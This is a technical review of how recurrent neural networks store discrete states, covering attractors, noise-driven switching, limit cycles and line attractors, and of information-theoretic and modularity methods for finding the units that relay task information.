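Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained to work as three latches. Each of the three inputs is usually 0 but occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of the three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore has to store eight memories, one for each combination of signs.

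From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. If the memories are the corners of a cube, its 12 edges join memories that differ in one bit. Three independent latches would have exactly one saddle of this kind per edge. The trained network has four more, and Sussillo and Barak note that two memories can have more than one saddle between them.

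To test whether the network uses the saddles, the strength of the input pulse for one transition was raised gradually from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the activity came closer to the saddle before returning to the original memory. Once the pulse was strong enough, the activity continued to the new memory. The saddle therefore marks the threshold for this transition.

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) treats saddles as part of the machine. It simplifies trained networks until only a few units are non-linear, retrains them, and assigns a symbol to each fixed point. As input pulses move the network from one memory to another, it passes through the symbols assigned to saddles. For the three-bit task with six ReLU units, the procedure produced a minimal machine in about 78% of attempts, compared with 29% for direct training. The simplified networks generally made more errors than the originals,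 so having the expected fixed points does not guarantee better performance.

A network can also have more attractors than the number of states its task needs. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes networks that judge whether two cues match. The first cue selects one of two fixed points, and the second moves the network to one of four attractors, one for each pair of cues. After the second cue, the task needs only two states, "match" and "no match".

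### Memory without attractors

A latch task may require attractors. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) states that even the one-bit version requires stable fixed points. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task converge to equivalent arrangements of fixed points even when their weights differ widely.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found a counterexample by penalizing similarity between networks. They trained a reference network on the three-bit task, then trained a second network with a penalty that grew with how well a linear function of its activity could predict the reference network's activity. The comparison left out the part of the activity that drives the output, because that part must match in any two networks that solve the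 same task.

The penalised networks held the three bits without fixed-point attractors. Their activity kept changing while the outputs stayed constant. Qian and Pehlevan obtained similar results on other tasks, and in some difficult conditions the alternative networks outperformed the standard ones. Ordinary training seems to favour attractors, but we cannot infer that a network has them just because it holds a discrete memory.

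### Switching driven by noise

Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. The networks have only one fixed point without input, yet they switch between discrete kinds of output, and the researchers traced this switching to particular units. The main networks had 150 ReLU units and three possible outputs, and they received 100 channels of fresh random noise at every step. The simplest target model has two states, each with a 95% chance of continuing at each step.

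Noise that averages zero can still raise a ReLU unit's average output, because the unit cuts off everything below zero and so the positive and negative values do not cancel. For example, a unit with a total input of −0.1 outputs 0. If noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, the unit outputs 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. Doubling the noise raises the average to 0.45. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) likewise finds that noise can shift the average activity around which a network settles.

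In Torre and colleagues' networks, the noise pushes the activity outwards and the recurrent connections pull it back, so it circulates in one direction around a closed orbit. The orbit grows with the variance of the noise. Because the single fixed point explains little of this movement, they started short runs from many places in the hidden space and measured how long the most likely output took to change. This divided the orbit into three kinds of region:

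| Region | Average steps until the output changes | Local behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 | Nearly all deviations shrink |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | Deviations grow in a few directions |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | The activity moves directly to the next cluster |

They then repeated runs from the same starting point with different noise. Runs that began in a cluster spread apart, with some leaving the cluster and others staying, while runs that began in a transition remained close together. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little effect on the path it takes during a transition.

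In the network trained on the two-state model, two triplets of units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start the switches. While the activity is in one cluster, the total input to one triplet is far below zero, so its units are silent. In the kick zone, the input is close to zero, and a small fluctuation can turn them on. They stay on during the transition and in the next cluster. The other triplet starts the return switch in the same way. Units within a triplet excite each other and inhibit the other triplet.

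Two larger groups, made up of about 70 units, integrate the noise. Each group excites its own members and one of the triplets, and inhibits the other group and the other triplet. Random input can therefore build up in a group over several steps until it turns on the kick neurons.

Torre and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the activity of the kick neurons by 0 or 2. Silencing the neurons kept the network in its current cluster, while doubling their activity made it overshoot the other cluster when it switched. For the larger groups, they removed or doubled the noise drive instead of changing the units' own activity, and saw the same two effects. Similar changes to units outside these groups did not disrupt the switching.

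These experiments show that switching depends on the kick neurons and on noise arriving through the larger groups. They do not test whether activating a triplet is enough to cause a switch. Doubling cannot test this because a silent unit's activity stays at 0 when doubled. The test would require turning on a silent triplet while the network is in a cluster.

The timing of the network's switches may also differ from its target's. In the two-state model, the chance of leaving a state is 5% at every step, however long the model has been there. A network that accumulates noise up to a threshold need not have a constant chance of switching, and Torre and colleagues describe its switching as quasi-periodic. They matched how often each output follows another, but that depends mainly on the average interval between switches, not on how regular the intervals are. They also compared whole sequences,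 which does not isolate this difference. The distribution of times spent in each cluster would directly show any difference in timing.

The same wiring appeared in networks with other targets. When the target was a model with three states that all connect to each other, the network formed three orbits, one for each pair of slow regions. For longer chains of states, the networks kept a single orbit and produced finer gradations by changing how their output weights aligned with it. All the targets had symmetric transitions and at most three outputs, so it is unclear whether less regular models would lead to the same mechanism.

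### States as phases of an oscillation

A network can also oscillate without noise and use the timing of the oscillation as its state. In *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations*, Murray (2023) trained a network of 100 tanh units on a task inspired by the card game SET. The network received three colours in sequence, each green, purple or red, and had to output +1 if all three were the same or all three were different, and −1 otherwise.

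Murray expected to find a set of attractors, with each colour moving the network from one to another. Instead, the activity followed a limit cycle, a closed loop to which it returns after a small disturbance. Purple moved the activity forward by about a third of a turn and red moved it back by a third. Green had only a slight effect, which Murray treated as zero. The sum of the shifts gives the answer:

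| Colours | Total shift | Position relative to "valid" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| purple, purple, purple | 360° | same | valid |
| green, purple, red | 0° | same | valid |
| purple, green, purple | 240° | 120° behind | invalid |
| red, green, red | −240° | 120° ahead | invalid |

The phase therefore works as a finite-state machine with three states, which counts in thirds of a turn and returns to its starting state after a full turn. Murray used this account to predict where particular invalid sequences would end, and the network's activity matched the predictions. A sine wave with a phase jump for each colour also reproduced the main features of the activity. But Murray did not intervene on the network, so a stronger test would be to push the activity forward by a third of a turn during a trial and check whether the answer changes as if the network had received purple.

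Each trial contained three colours, and the network classified all 27 possible sequences correctly. This does not show that it could count shifts indefinitely, because phase errors may accumulate over longer sequences. A limit cycle corrects deviations away from the loop but not along it. For example, if each green moved the phase by 5°, twelve greens would leave the network halfway to the next state. A latch built from attractors would remove such small errors between inputs.

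Identifying the state from a hidden vector also requires knowing the time, because the activity passes through every part of the loop in every state. The same vector can stand for "valid" at one moment and "invalid" a third of a cycle later, so clustering the vectors from all time steps would mix the states together. To recover the automaton, a researcher has to compare vectors from the same point in the trial or measure their phase against an undisturbed oscillation.

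### Evidence on a continuum

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed sentiment networks that produce a discrete classification from a continuous memory. They searched for fixed points with the input at zero and found about 500 for each network design. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which they describe in most detail, these points lay along a curve. Positive words moved the hidden state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

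On a continuous line, more searches would find more points, so the number 500 is not a count of states. Sussillo and Barak's 600 searches, by contrast, kept finding the same 26 points.

The eigenvalues explain how the LSTM remembers a word. Near a fixed point, a word that the network reads $k$ steps before the end changes the final hidden state by approximately

$$\lambda^k \, (\ell^\top J x)\, r$$

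Here $x$ is the word's input vector, and the matrix $J$ converts it into an immediate change in the hidden state. The vector $\ell$ determines how much of that change enters the slowest direction, and $r$ is the direction in which the state then moves. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that $r$ points along the line of fixed points. The product $\ell^\top J x$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words.

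The time constant, $1/|\ln|\lambda||$, is the number of words after which about 37% of an effect remains. It was about 1,000 words in the slowest direction, so an effect in that direction would keep about 84% of its strength over 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 words, so effects in those directions would keep only 17% over the same length. The network therefore retains early evidence mainly as a position along one line.

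On this account, the network mostly adds up positive and negative words. This fits the LSTM's modest advantage over a model that ignored word order. The LSTM classified 95.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% for the simpler model, but it did worse on IMDB film reviews, with 86.9% against 88.5%. The account does not explain how a network might process a phrase such as "not bad".

The linear approximation had an error of about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the large loss of accuracy comes from the approximation, not from using a linear model.

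Whether such a memory counts as continuous can depend on the timescale. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two graded values. The trained network had a plane of slow points that could hold any pair of values for a trial of about 30 seconds. In 1,000-second simulations, however, the activity drifted slowly across the plane. Only two points on the plane were fixed, to within numerical precision, and one was a saddle.

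### What a transition table leaves out

The four mechanisms differ in where the network holds its state and in what changes it:

| Task | Where the state is held | What changes it | Evidence about units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit latch | Eight attractors | A pulse strong enough to cross a saddle | Analysis of the whole population |
| Two-state hidden Markov model | Two slow regions of an orbit | Accumulated noise | Six kick neurons and about 70 integrating units, tested by intervention |
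| SET-inspired task | Phase of a limit cycle | A colour, which shifts the phase | Analysis of the whole population |
| Sentiment | Position along a line | Each positive or negative word | Analysis of the whole population |

Only Torre and colleagues tested whether a few units were responsible. The other studies described activity along directions that combine many units, so they could not have shown whether a small group was enough. A line attractor could run parallel to the axis of one unit, which would then look like the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found. The six kick neurons in Torre and colleagues' network are not the whole mechanism, because the noise has to build up elsewhere. Knocking out units at particular time steps could distinguish those that start a switch from those that maintain a state afterwards.

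A transition table for any of these networks would also omit how the network responds to inputs between the listed symbols. Suppose a network receives two half-strength inputs, far apart in time. In the latch network, a pulse too weak to reach the saddle dies away, so the second has no more effect than the first. On a line attractor, the two inputs together have roughly the effect of one full-strength word. On a limit cycle, two shifts of 60° would add up to 120° if the shift is proportional to input strength. In the noise-driven network, a weak push towards a kick zone should make a switch more likely but not certain.

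## Measuring which units relay information from input to output

Torre and colleagues found their kick neurons only after mapping how the whole network's state changes over time. Ranking sets of units directly from their recorded activity would be quicker. Hintze and Adami (2023) proposed a score for doing this, called relay information, in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on feedforward networks that recognise handwritten digits, and Hintze later worked with Najam and Schossau to extend it to recurrent networks.

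### The definition

Relay information involves four variables: the known variable that the network should report ($X_{in}$), the network's answer ($X_{out}$), the set of hidden units being tested ($Y_R$) and the remaining hidden units ($Y_0$). For the digits, $X_{in}$ is the image's label, from 0 to 9, rather than the image.

The definition builds on the information that three variables share:

$$I(X_{in};X_{out};Y) = I(X_{in};X_{out}) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y)$$

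The first term on the right is how much the answer reveals about the label. The second is how much it still reveals to someone who already knows the values of the units in $Y$. The difference is the part of the shared information that these units account for. If $Y$ is the whole hidden layer, the second term is zero, because the image can affect the output only through that layer.

Relay information conditions every term on the remaining units:

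$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out};Y_R\mid Y_0) = I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_0) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_R, Y_0)$$

The last term is again zero, since $Y_R$ and $Y_0$ together make up the layer. Relay information is therefore the information that the label and the answer still share once the values in $Y_0$ are known. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the information that passes through a set of units and not through the rest of the layer.

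Hintze and Adami condition on $Y_0$ because a unit may copy a relaying unit without affecting the output. Such an inert copy would seem to share information with both the input and the output. They expected few inert copies in their digit networks but thought they might be more common in recurrent ones.

They also calculate relay information for one digit at a time, replacing the label with a yes-or-no variable such as "the image shows a 3". If all ten digits are equally common, this variable has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so no set of units can relay more than that about a single digit.

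### Two values per unit

The hidden units take continuous values between −1 and 1, but the entropies in the formula require discrete ones. Hintze and Adami therefore coarse-grain each unit separately. They use k-means to split the values that the unit takes across the images into two clusters, and record each value as 0 or 1 depending on its cluster.

In earlier work they split each unit's values at the median, which puts half of the images in each group. Suppose a unit is near +1 for images of a 3, which make up a tenth of the data, and near −1 for everything else. K-means puts the boundary in the gap between these values, and the unit then carries the full 0.47 bits about whether the image shows a 3. A boundary at the median would lie among the values near −1, so the upper half would contain all the 3s and four times as many other images, and the measured information would fall to 0.11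 bits.

Twenty units with two values each have about a million possible patterns, but there were only 60,000 training images. If the patterns were equally likely, most would never occur in the data and the entropy estimates would be badly wrong. Hintze and Adami argue that training confines the network to a small number of patterns. They measured an entropy of 3.319 bits for the hidden layer, about the same as for ten equally common patterns. This is strikingly low, because it implies that nearly all images of a digit produce the same pattern despite differences in handwriting. A network whose hidden patterns vary more would need more data for reliable entropy estimates.

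### Removing units one at a time

The formula scores a given set of units but does not say which sets to try. Twenty units have more than a million subsets, and the number doubles with each additional unit. Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking further ahead:

1. Put every hidden unit in $Y_R$.
2. Try moving each unit in turn from $Y_R$ to $Y_0$, and calculate the relay information of the set that remains.
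3. Permanently move the unit whose removal costs the least.
4. Repeat until no units are left.

For 20 units this takes 210 calculations. The result is an order of removal, with the least important units first, and a loss for each unit:

$$\Delta I(n) = I_R(\text{set with } n) - I_R(\text{set without } n)$$

In an appendix, Hintze and Adami prove that removing a group of units can never cost less than removing the cheapest single unit. Suppose that unit 3 costs less than unit 1 or unit 2. The cost of removing units 1 and 2 together is

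$$\Delta I_{12} = \Delta I_1 + I(X_{out};Y_2\mid Y_3)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so removing both units has at least as large an effect as removing unit 1 alone, and therefore a larger effect than removing unit 3.

This does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best set of every size. Suppose that units 1 and 2 together determine a random bit exactly, although neither carries any information about it alone, and that unit 3 gives the same bit with a 10% error rate. The algorithm removes unit 3 first, because that loses no information, whereas removing unit 1 or 2 would lose 0.47 bits. The next removal leaves a single unit that carries no information about the bit, although unit 3 alone would have carried 0.53 bits. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that this kind of redundancy can lead the algorithm to the wrong set. They suggest following several branches whenever removals tie,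 which would take much more computing time, but did not try this because they expected redundant sets to be uncommon.

The loss is also a poor score for units in a group where every unit is necessary, because the first removal destroys all the information and later removals cause no further loss. Hintze and Adami therefore also give each unit an aggregated score, the sum of all losses up to that point in the removal order. All the members of such a group then get a high score, including those with no loss of their own.

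### A network assembled from ten digit recognisers

Hintze and Adami tested the method on a network for which they knew the right answer in advance. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units and one output, to recognise one digit each. They then joined these into one network with 20 hidden units and set all the weights between the parts to zero, without further training. Each digit's output therefore depends on only two hidden units.

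The small networks reached 98% accuracy, though always answering "no" would score about 90%, because nine in ten images show another digit. For comparison, Hintze and Adami trained an ordinary network, also with 20 hidden units, on all ten digits at once until it reached 96%.

In the assembled network, both the loss and the aggregated score identified the correct pair of units for each digit, apart from some sampling noise. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many units in no clear pattern. Many of these units had a high aggregated score but little or no loss of their own, which Hintze and Adami interpret as redundancy. They call this spreading of information "smearing."

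With 20 units, it was still possible to test every subset and check the greedy algorithm against the results. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets contained more information than those the algorithm found, so its choices ranked near the top but were not necessarily the best. For example, 0.9% of the 184,756 ways to choose ten units out of 20 would be about 1,660 sets.

The network should depend on the hidden sets with high relay information. Hintze and Adami tested this by setting the units in each set to zero and measuring the damage. Larger sets contain more information and cause more damage when zeroed, so a correlation between relay information and damage could simply reflect set size. They therefore ran a regression that included both set size and relay information.

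For every digit in both networks, damage correlated at least about twice as strongly with relay information as with set size. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, their squares give the share of the variation that each factor explains on its own, so relay information explained at least about four times as much as size did. The p-values were close to zero, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the sets overlap heavily and are not independent observations.

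The relationship therefore holds in both the ordinary network and the one built with separate modules. But it is a trend across many sets, and a particular unit with high relay information may still be dispensable.

Sardar and colleagues used the same measure to study dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting. They trained 100 digit networks at each dropout rate. Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates, but the networks with less smearing better resisted images altered to fool them. This suggests that smearing does not explain why dropout helps against such images.

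### Copies and keys

Whether a redundant unit gets a high or low score depends on the conditioning, as two small examples show. In each, a network has to report one random bit $X$ and does so without error, using only two hidden units.

In the first example, both units copy $X$. In the second, one unit holds a random key $K$, a fair coin flip independent of $X$. The other holds $K \text{ XOR } X$, which is 1 if $K$ and $X$ differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither unit alone carries any information about $X$, but the output stage recovers $X$ by taking the XOR of the two.

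In both examples, the two units together relay 1 bit. Now remove one unit and calculate the relay information of the other:

- **Without conditioning.** The remaining copy still determines $X$, so it relays 1 bit and the loss is 0. The remaining half of the encrypted pair says nothing about $X$, so it relays 0 bits and the loss is 1.
- **Conditioning on the removed unit.** An observer who knows the removed copy already knows $X$, so the remaining copy has nothing to add. It relays 0 bits and the loss is 1. An observer who knows only the key still knows nothing about $X$, so the other unit supplies the whole bit. It relays 1 bit and the loss is 0.

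The two-unit parity network from earlier lies between these extremes, with the parity as the known variable:

| Units | Loss without conditioning | Loss with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the bit | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ and $v$ in the parity network | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Random key and encrypted bit | 1 | 0 |

The two columns give opposite rankings. In a network without errors, the loss without conditioning is the information that the remaining units do not supply, while the loss with conditioning is the information that the removed units carry by themselves. Both are reasonable measures, but only the loss without conditioning corresponds to how much the network depends on a unit.

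Hintze and Adami define relay information with conditioning, but their description of the results fits the version without it. They write that removing a redundant unit loses no information, and they call information encrypted when removing any one unit loses all of it. With the conditioning, removing one of two copies would lose all the information, and removing half of an encrypted pair would lose none.

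The paper contains three different calculations. The definition conditions on all the removed units, including the one under test. The printed algorithm conditions only on units removed in earlier rounds. The appendix uses no conditioning and states that removing one of two identical units loses no information. With two units, the algorithm and the appendix agree. With three units that carry the same bit, all three calculations differ. The bit counts as lost at the first removal under the definition, at the second under the algorithm and at the third under the appendix.

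The printed algorithm also contradicts Hintze and Adami's text. The algorithm picks the unit whose removal leaves the least information, which would discard the most important unit first, whereas the text describes discarding the least important first. The paper therefore does not settle which version produced the results. Anyone reusing the method should check the calculation in Hintzelab's *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper's public code repository, and run it on the two examples above.

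The conditioning can also reduce a relaying unit's own score to zero, which Hintze and Adami did not intend. This happens when an inert unit in $Y_0$ is a perfect copy of a relaying unit in $Y_R$, because conditioning on the copy removes the relaying unit's contribution along with the false one.

Even without conditioning, a zero loss can mean either that a unit is redundant or irrelevant, or that it belonged to an encrypted pair whose other unit had already been removed. Either explanation could apply to the units in the ordinary digit network that had high aggregated scores but no loss of their own. Restoring the full network and removing each of these units alone would distinguish the two cases, because removing a redundant unit would again cause no loss.

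Knockout results usually agree with the version without conditioning. Disabling one of two copies does no harm if the output can use either, but disabling either half of an encrypted pair reduces the network to guessing. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial network of 24 components that includes a module with two redundant members. Disabling one member had little effect, while disabling both removed the function.

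The same network contains an exception, an active component with an unused duplicate. Disabling the active component impairs the network, but substituting the duplicate restores the function. If the two components carry the same values, an information measure would treat the active one as redundant because the duplicate still contains the information, but the network has no connection that would let it use the duplicate automatically.

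### Following information through a recurrent network

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, applied the method to simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. They used two tasks, each with three things to report:

- In the memory task, the network receives readings from three sensors and has to report whether each was above or below its mean.
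- In the block task, a block moves past a camera, and the network has to report its size, brightness and direction.

After the last informative input, the network received between one and five blank inputs before it had to answer. Some networks trained with a fixed delay, and others with one that varied randomly between sequences.

Every network had 12 recurrent units and a linear output layer. For each combination of design, task and delay condition, Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks to at least 98% accuracy, for a total of 720. If a network hadn't reached this level after 2,000 passes through the data, they started again with a new one. The results therefore describe only networks that solved their task, even for simple designs that might often fail.

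They ran the greedy algorithm separately for each of the three features the networks had to report, then set groups of the highest-ranked units to zero. Knocking out the units identified for block size, for example, reduced accuracy on size more than on brightness or direction. The same pattern appeared in both tasks and all three designs, in networks trained with variable delays. The effects partly overlapped because many units relayed information about more than one feature. Knocking out a large group reduced accuracy on all three.

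In a recurrent network, the units that relay information can change from one step to the next, so Hintze and colleagues calculated relay information separately at each step of the memory task. The three sensor readings arrived at steps 4, 7 and 10. In the GRU and the LSTM, the information from each reading settled into a set of units within about three steps and mostly stayed there. In the simple network, the information kept moving from one set of units to another.

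GRUs and LSTMs can easily keep information in the same units because they have gates. In the convention used here, each GRU unit keeps its old value when the update gate is near 0. A simple network has no gates and multiplies the whole hidden state by the same matrix at each step, which mixes the units unless training happens to produce weights that keep them separate.

Even so, the simple networks clearly moved their information only when they were trained with a single fixed delay. When the delay varied during training, they kept it in place much as the GRUs and LSTMs did.

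A ring of three units illustrates a likely reason. Suppose each unit passes its value to the next, a bit enters at unit 1, and the output layer reads unit 3. The bit reaches unit 2 after one step and unit 3 after two, then returns to unit 1. The network gives the right answer at delays of 2 and 5, but not at 1, 3 or 4. Training with a fixed delay of 2 would never reveal the errors at other delays. With delays that vary from 1 to 5, the same output weights have to work at all five steps, and the simplest way to achieve this is to keep the bit in one place.

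The simple networks with fixed delays moved information without losing it, since they still answered at least 98% of their trials correctly. The route was not random either. The relay calculation combines many sequences at the same time step, so it can find a bit in unit 3 at that step only if the bit is there in most of the sequences. Hintze and colleagues suggest that simple networks have trouble preserving information over long sequences because it tends to diffuse randomly, but their results support the narrower claim that these networks did not need to keep information in place unless the delays varied.

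State-like units are harder to find when information moves between units. In the ring, the hidden state as a whole holds the bit at every step, but no single unit meets the condition of holding, since each contains the bit only one step in three. A researcher who tested unit 3 only when the network answers would mistake it for a memory cell. In the network that Murray trained on the SET-inspired task, the meaning of the hidden vector also depends on the time.

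Hintze and colleagues also compared relay information with the whole hidden state by projecting the 12 units of one simple network onto two dimensions. They found eight groups of points, one for each combination of the three bits. They report that removing the units with the least relay information made the groups easier to separate, while removing units in random order did not.

This comparison uses only one network. The figure caption also either reverses the direction of two of its three measures of separation or swaps their names, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Hintze and colleagues suggest that each group is an attractor, but a projection shows only where the hidden states lie. Testing for attractors would require perturbing the network or searching for fixed points.

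### One unit with several levels

The recurrent networks spread each piece of information over several units, and some units relayed more than one piece. To explain how this is possible, Hintze and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit with four values:

| Value of the unit | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | dark | large |
| −0.2 | dark | small |
| 0.2 | bright | small |
| 1.0 | bright | large |

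The sign gives the brightness and the distance from zero gives the size, so the unit holds 2 bits. They offer this as an illustration and do not report finding such a unit in a trained network.

If the four values are equally common, coarse-graining to two values, as in the digit study, would hide half of this unit's information. K-means with two clusters would put the boundary at zero, so the coarse-grained unit would carry 1 bit about brightness and nothing about size, although both can be recovered from the original values. Repeating the analysis with three or four clusters per unit would show whether the results depend on the number of clusters, but it would require sampling many more patterns.

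### Relaying without computing

High relay information does not show that a unit computes anything. For example, the unit $w$ described earlier can relay the latest input bit in full without doing any computation.

Units that compute the answer can also relay 0 bits by this measure. In the parity network, units $u$ and $v$ together compute the answer, but they relay 0 bits when $X_{in}$ is the latest input bit and $X_{out}$ is the updated parity, because these two variables share no information. In the same network, $u$ and $v$ relay 1 bit if $X_{in}$ is instead the correct parity of the whole string.

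In the digit networks, using the label as $X_{in}$ similarly hides the computation. The network has to compute the label from 784 pixels, and the formula counts the result as information relayed from the input. A hidden unit with high relay information may have helped compute the label, but its score would be the same if the network had received the label directly.

Hintze and colleagues apply the method to recurrent networks only at steps after all the relevant information has arrived. Their example is a network that keeps a running sum of inputs that can be −1, 0 or 1. While inputs are still arriving, each new hidden state depends on the old sum as well as the latest input, so it does not simply relay an input to an output, and they say the method does not apply. If the network only has to report at the end whether the sum was positive or negative, the final hidden state lies between a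 known variable and the answer, and the method can identify the units that hold the result.

This restriction makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out the steps at which the network combines its inputs. In the block task, the network has to compare the block's positions at different times to find its direction. The method can identify the units that hold the direction during the delay, but other units may have made the comparison earlier and no longer carry any trace of it.

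Any measure based only on recorded values has this limit, however carefully the steps are chosen. Suppose units A and B always have the same value, but A drives the output and B has no outgoing connections. Swapping their names would leave the recorded data unchanged, so no formula applied to these data can identify which unit the network uses. Disabling each unit in turn would show which one it is.

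In *Functional Information Decomposition*, Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2025), including Hintze and Adami, point out that different systems can produce identical observations. Suppose two inputs to a unit were always equal in the recorded data. The unit's output would look the same whether it was active when both inputs were active, when at least one was, or whenever the first was. Bohm and colleagues propose measuring information from the system's complete table of inputs and outputs, which would include the cases where the two inputs differ. For an artificial network, an experimenter can fill in missing rows by setting the inputs directly, although a complete table is practical only for small parts of a network.

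### The earlier measure of representation

Relay information grew out of a measure of representation that Marstaller, Hintze and Adami published in 2013. It is the information that a network's internal state has about its environment beyond what the current input already provides:

$$R = I(E;M\mid S)$$

Here $E$ is the state of the environment, $M$ is the network's internal state and $S$ is the current sensory input. Conditioning on $S$ excludes units that only reflect that input. Relay information is not conditioned on $S$, and it counts only information that also appears in the output.

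The two measures can therefore disagree about the same unit. In each of these cases, a single unit holds one random bit, and no other unit carries it:

| What the unit holds | What the network reports | Representation | Relay information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current input bit | That bit | 0 | 1 |
| An earlier input bit | That bit | 1 | 1 |
| An earlier input bit | Something unrelated | 1 | 0 |

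Representation identifies units that hold memory, even if the network never uses it, while relay information identifies units that pass information to the output, even if they hold no memory. Only the unit in the middle row does both. A search for finite-state structure needs to find units of this kind, because a state has to outlast the input that produced it and affect what the network does later.

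During the delay in the memory task, every input is blank, so conditioning on the current input makes no difference. Any unit with high relay information then must be holding information from an earlier step. In a task where informative inputs keep arriving, a researcher would need to calculate relay information both with and without conditioning on the current input, because a unit that copies the current input could otherwise be mistaken for one that stores earlier information.

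## Grouping units by activity, wiring and task

Relay information measures how much information about a known variable passes through a set of units. Other researchers first divide the whole network into groups and then investigate what each group does. They group units that are active together, connect mainly to each other, or vary in the same tasks. Each choice assumes that units with a common function share that property. Experimenters still have to disturb each group to find out whether it has a function.

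### Modules of correlated units

If two units tend to rise and fall together, their correlation is close to 1. If one tends to rise when the other falls, it is close to −1. A researcher can treat correlations as links between units and look for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. Modularity measures how well a division achieves this. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, use a formula that Newman published in 2004:

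$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(s_i, s_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of unit $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total strength of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is the share of link strength inside the groups, minus the share expected if the links were random but each unit kept the same total link strength.

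Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.2. Each unit's total is 1.2, and $m$ is 2.4.

| Groups | Share of strength inside groups | Share expected by chance | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| all four together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

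The division into {1, 2} and {3, 4} has the highest $Q$. If the correlations between the two groups fell to 0, $Q$ would be 0.5, the maximum for any division into two groups. A network of 100 units has far too many divisions to check, so an algorithm moves units between groups until $Q$ stops rising.

The modularity formula requires non-negative links, so Tomoda and colleagues use the absolute value of each correlation. This can change the groups. Suppose units 1 and 2 rise with some variable, units 3 and 4 fall with it, and every correlation between two units is 0.8 or −0.8. Without the signs, all the links are equally strong and the four units form one group. A version of modularity that accounts for signs would separate units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4.

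In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 100 units to compare two noisy signals and choose the one with the higher mean. They then grouped the units by their signed correlations during the task and found four modules. The average activity of one module rose with the accumulated difference between the signals (a correlation of 0.78), and that of another fell with it (−0.86). In 100 further networks, these correlations averaged 0.73 and −0.74. The other two modules responded to the input that marks when to wait and when to answer.

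To test whether the network uses these modules, Tanner and colleagues cut the connections from one module to the output. Without module 1, accuracy dropped to nearly 0% on trials where signal 1 was the right choice and did not change on the others. Cutting off module 2 had the opposite effect. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy near 0% implies that the network chose the same signal almost every time. The modules therefore separate evidence for one answer from evidence for the other. An observer could still estimate the accumulated difference from either module, so they don't represent two different variables.

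Units in the same module also differ in their activity. When Tanner and colleagues replaced each unit's activity with its module's average, the result correlated with the original activity at about 0.7, which means the average accounts for roughly half of the variance.

The modules also change with the task. In a network trained on two tasks, units joined different modules in different tasks, so Tanner and colleagues could identify the current task from the division into modules alone. A correlation module therefore describes a network under particular conditions, and pooling recordings from several tasks may produce module boundaries that fit none of them.

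### What determines the boundaries

Tanner and colleagues traced the boundaries between modules to the weights, starting with networks that have no recurrent connections. When two input units sent random signals to 100 others, the units fell into modules according to the signs of their incoming weights. For example, two units that each have a positive weight from the first input and a negative weight from the second respond in the same direction to each input, so they tend to rise and fall together. Two inputs allow only four combinations of signs. Ten inputs allow 1,024, more than the number of units, so the exact combination matters less than how similar two units' incoming weights are overall.

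In recurrent networks, the similarity of the recurrent weights was a poor guide to the correlations. The Jacobian did better. It has one row per unit, and two units with similar rows respond similarly to small changes in the rest of the network. Tanner and colleagues compared row similarity with the correlations in 50 networks per task:

| Task | Jacobian near fixed points | Jacobian averaged along the network's path |
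|---|---|---|
| Choose the signal with the higher mean | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Remember a "go" or "no-go" signal | 0.18 | 0.27 |

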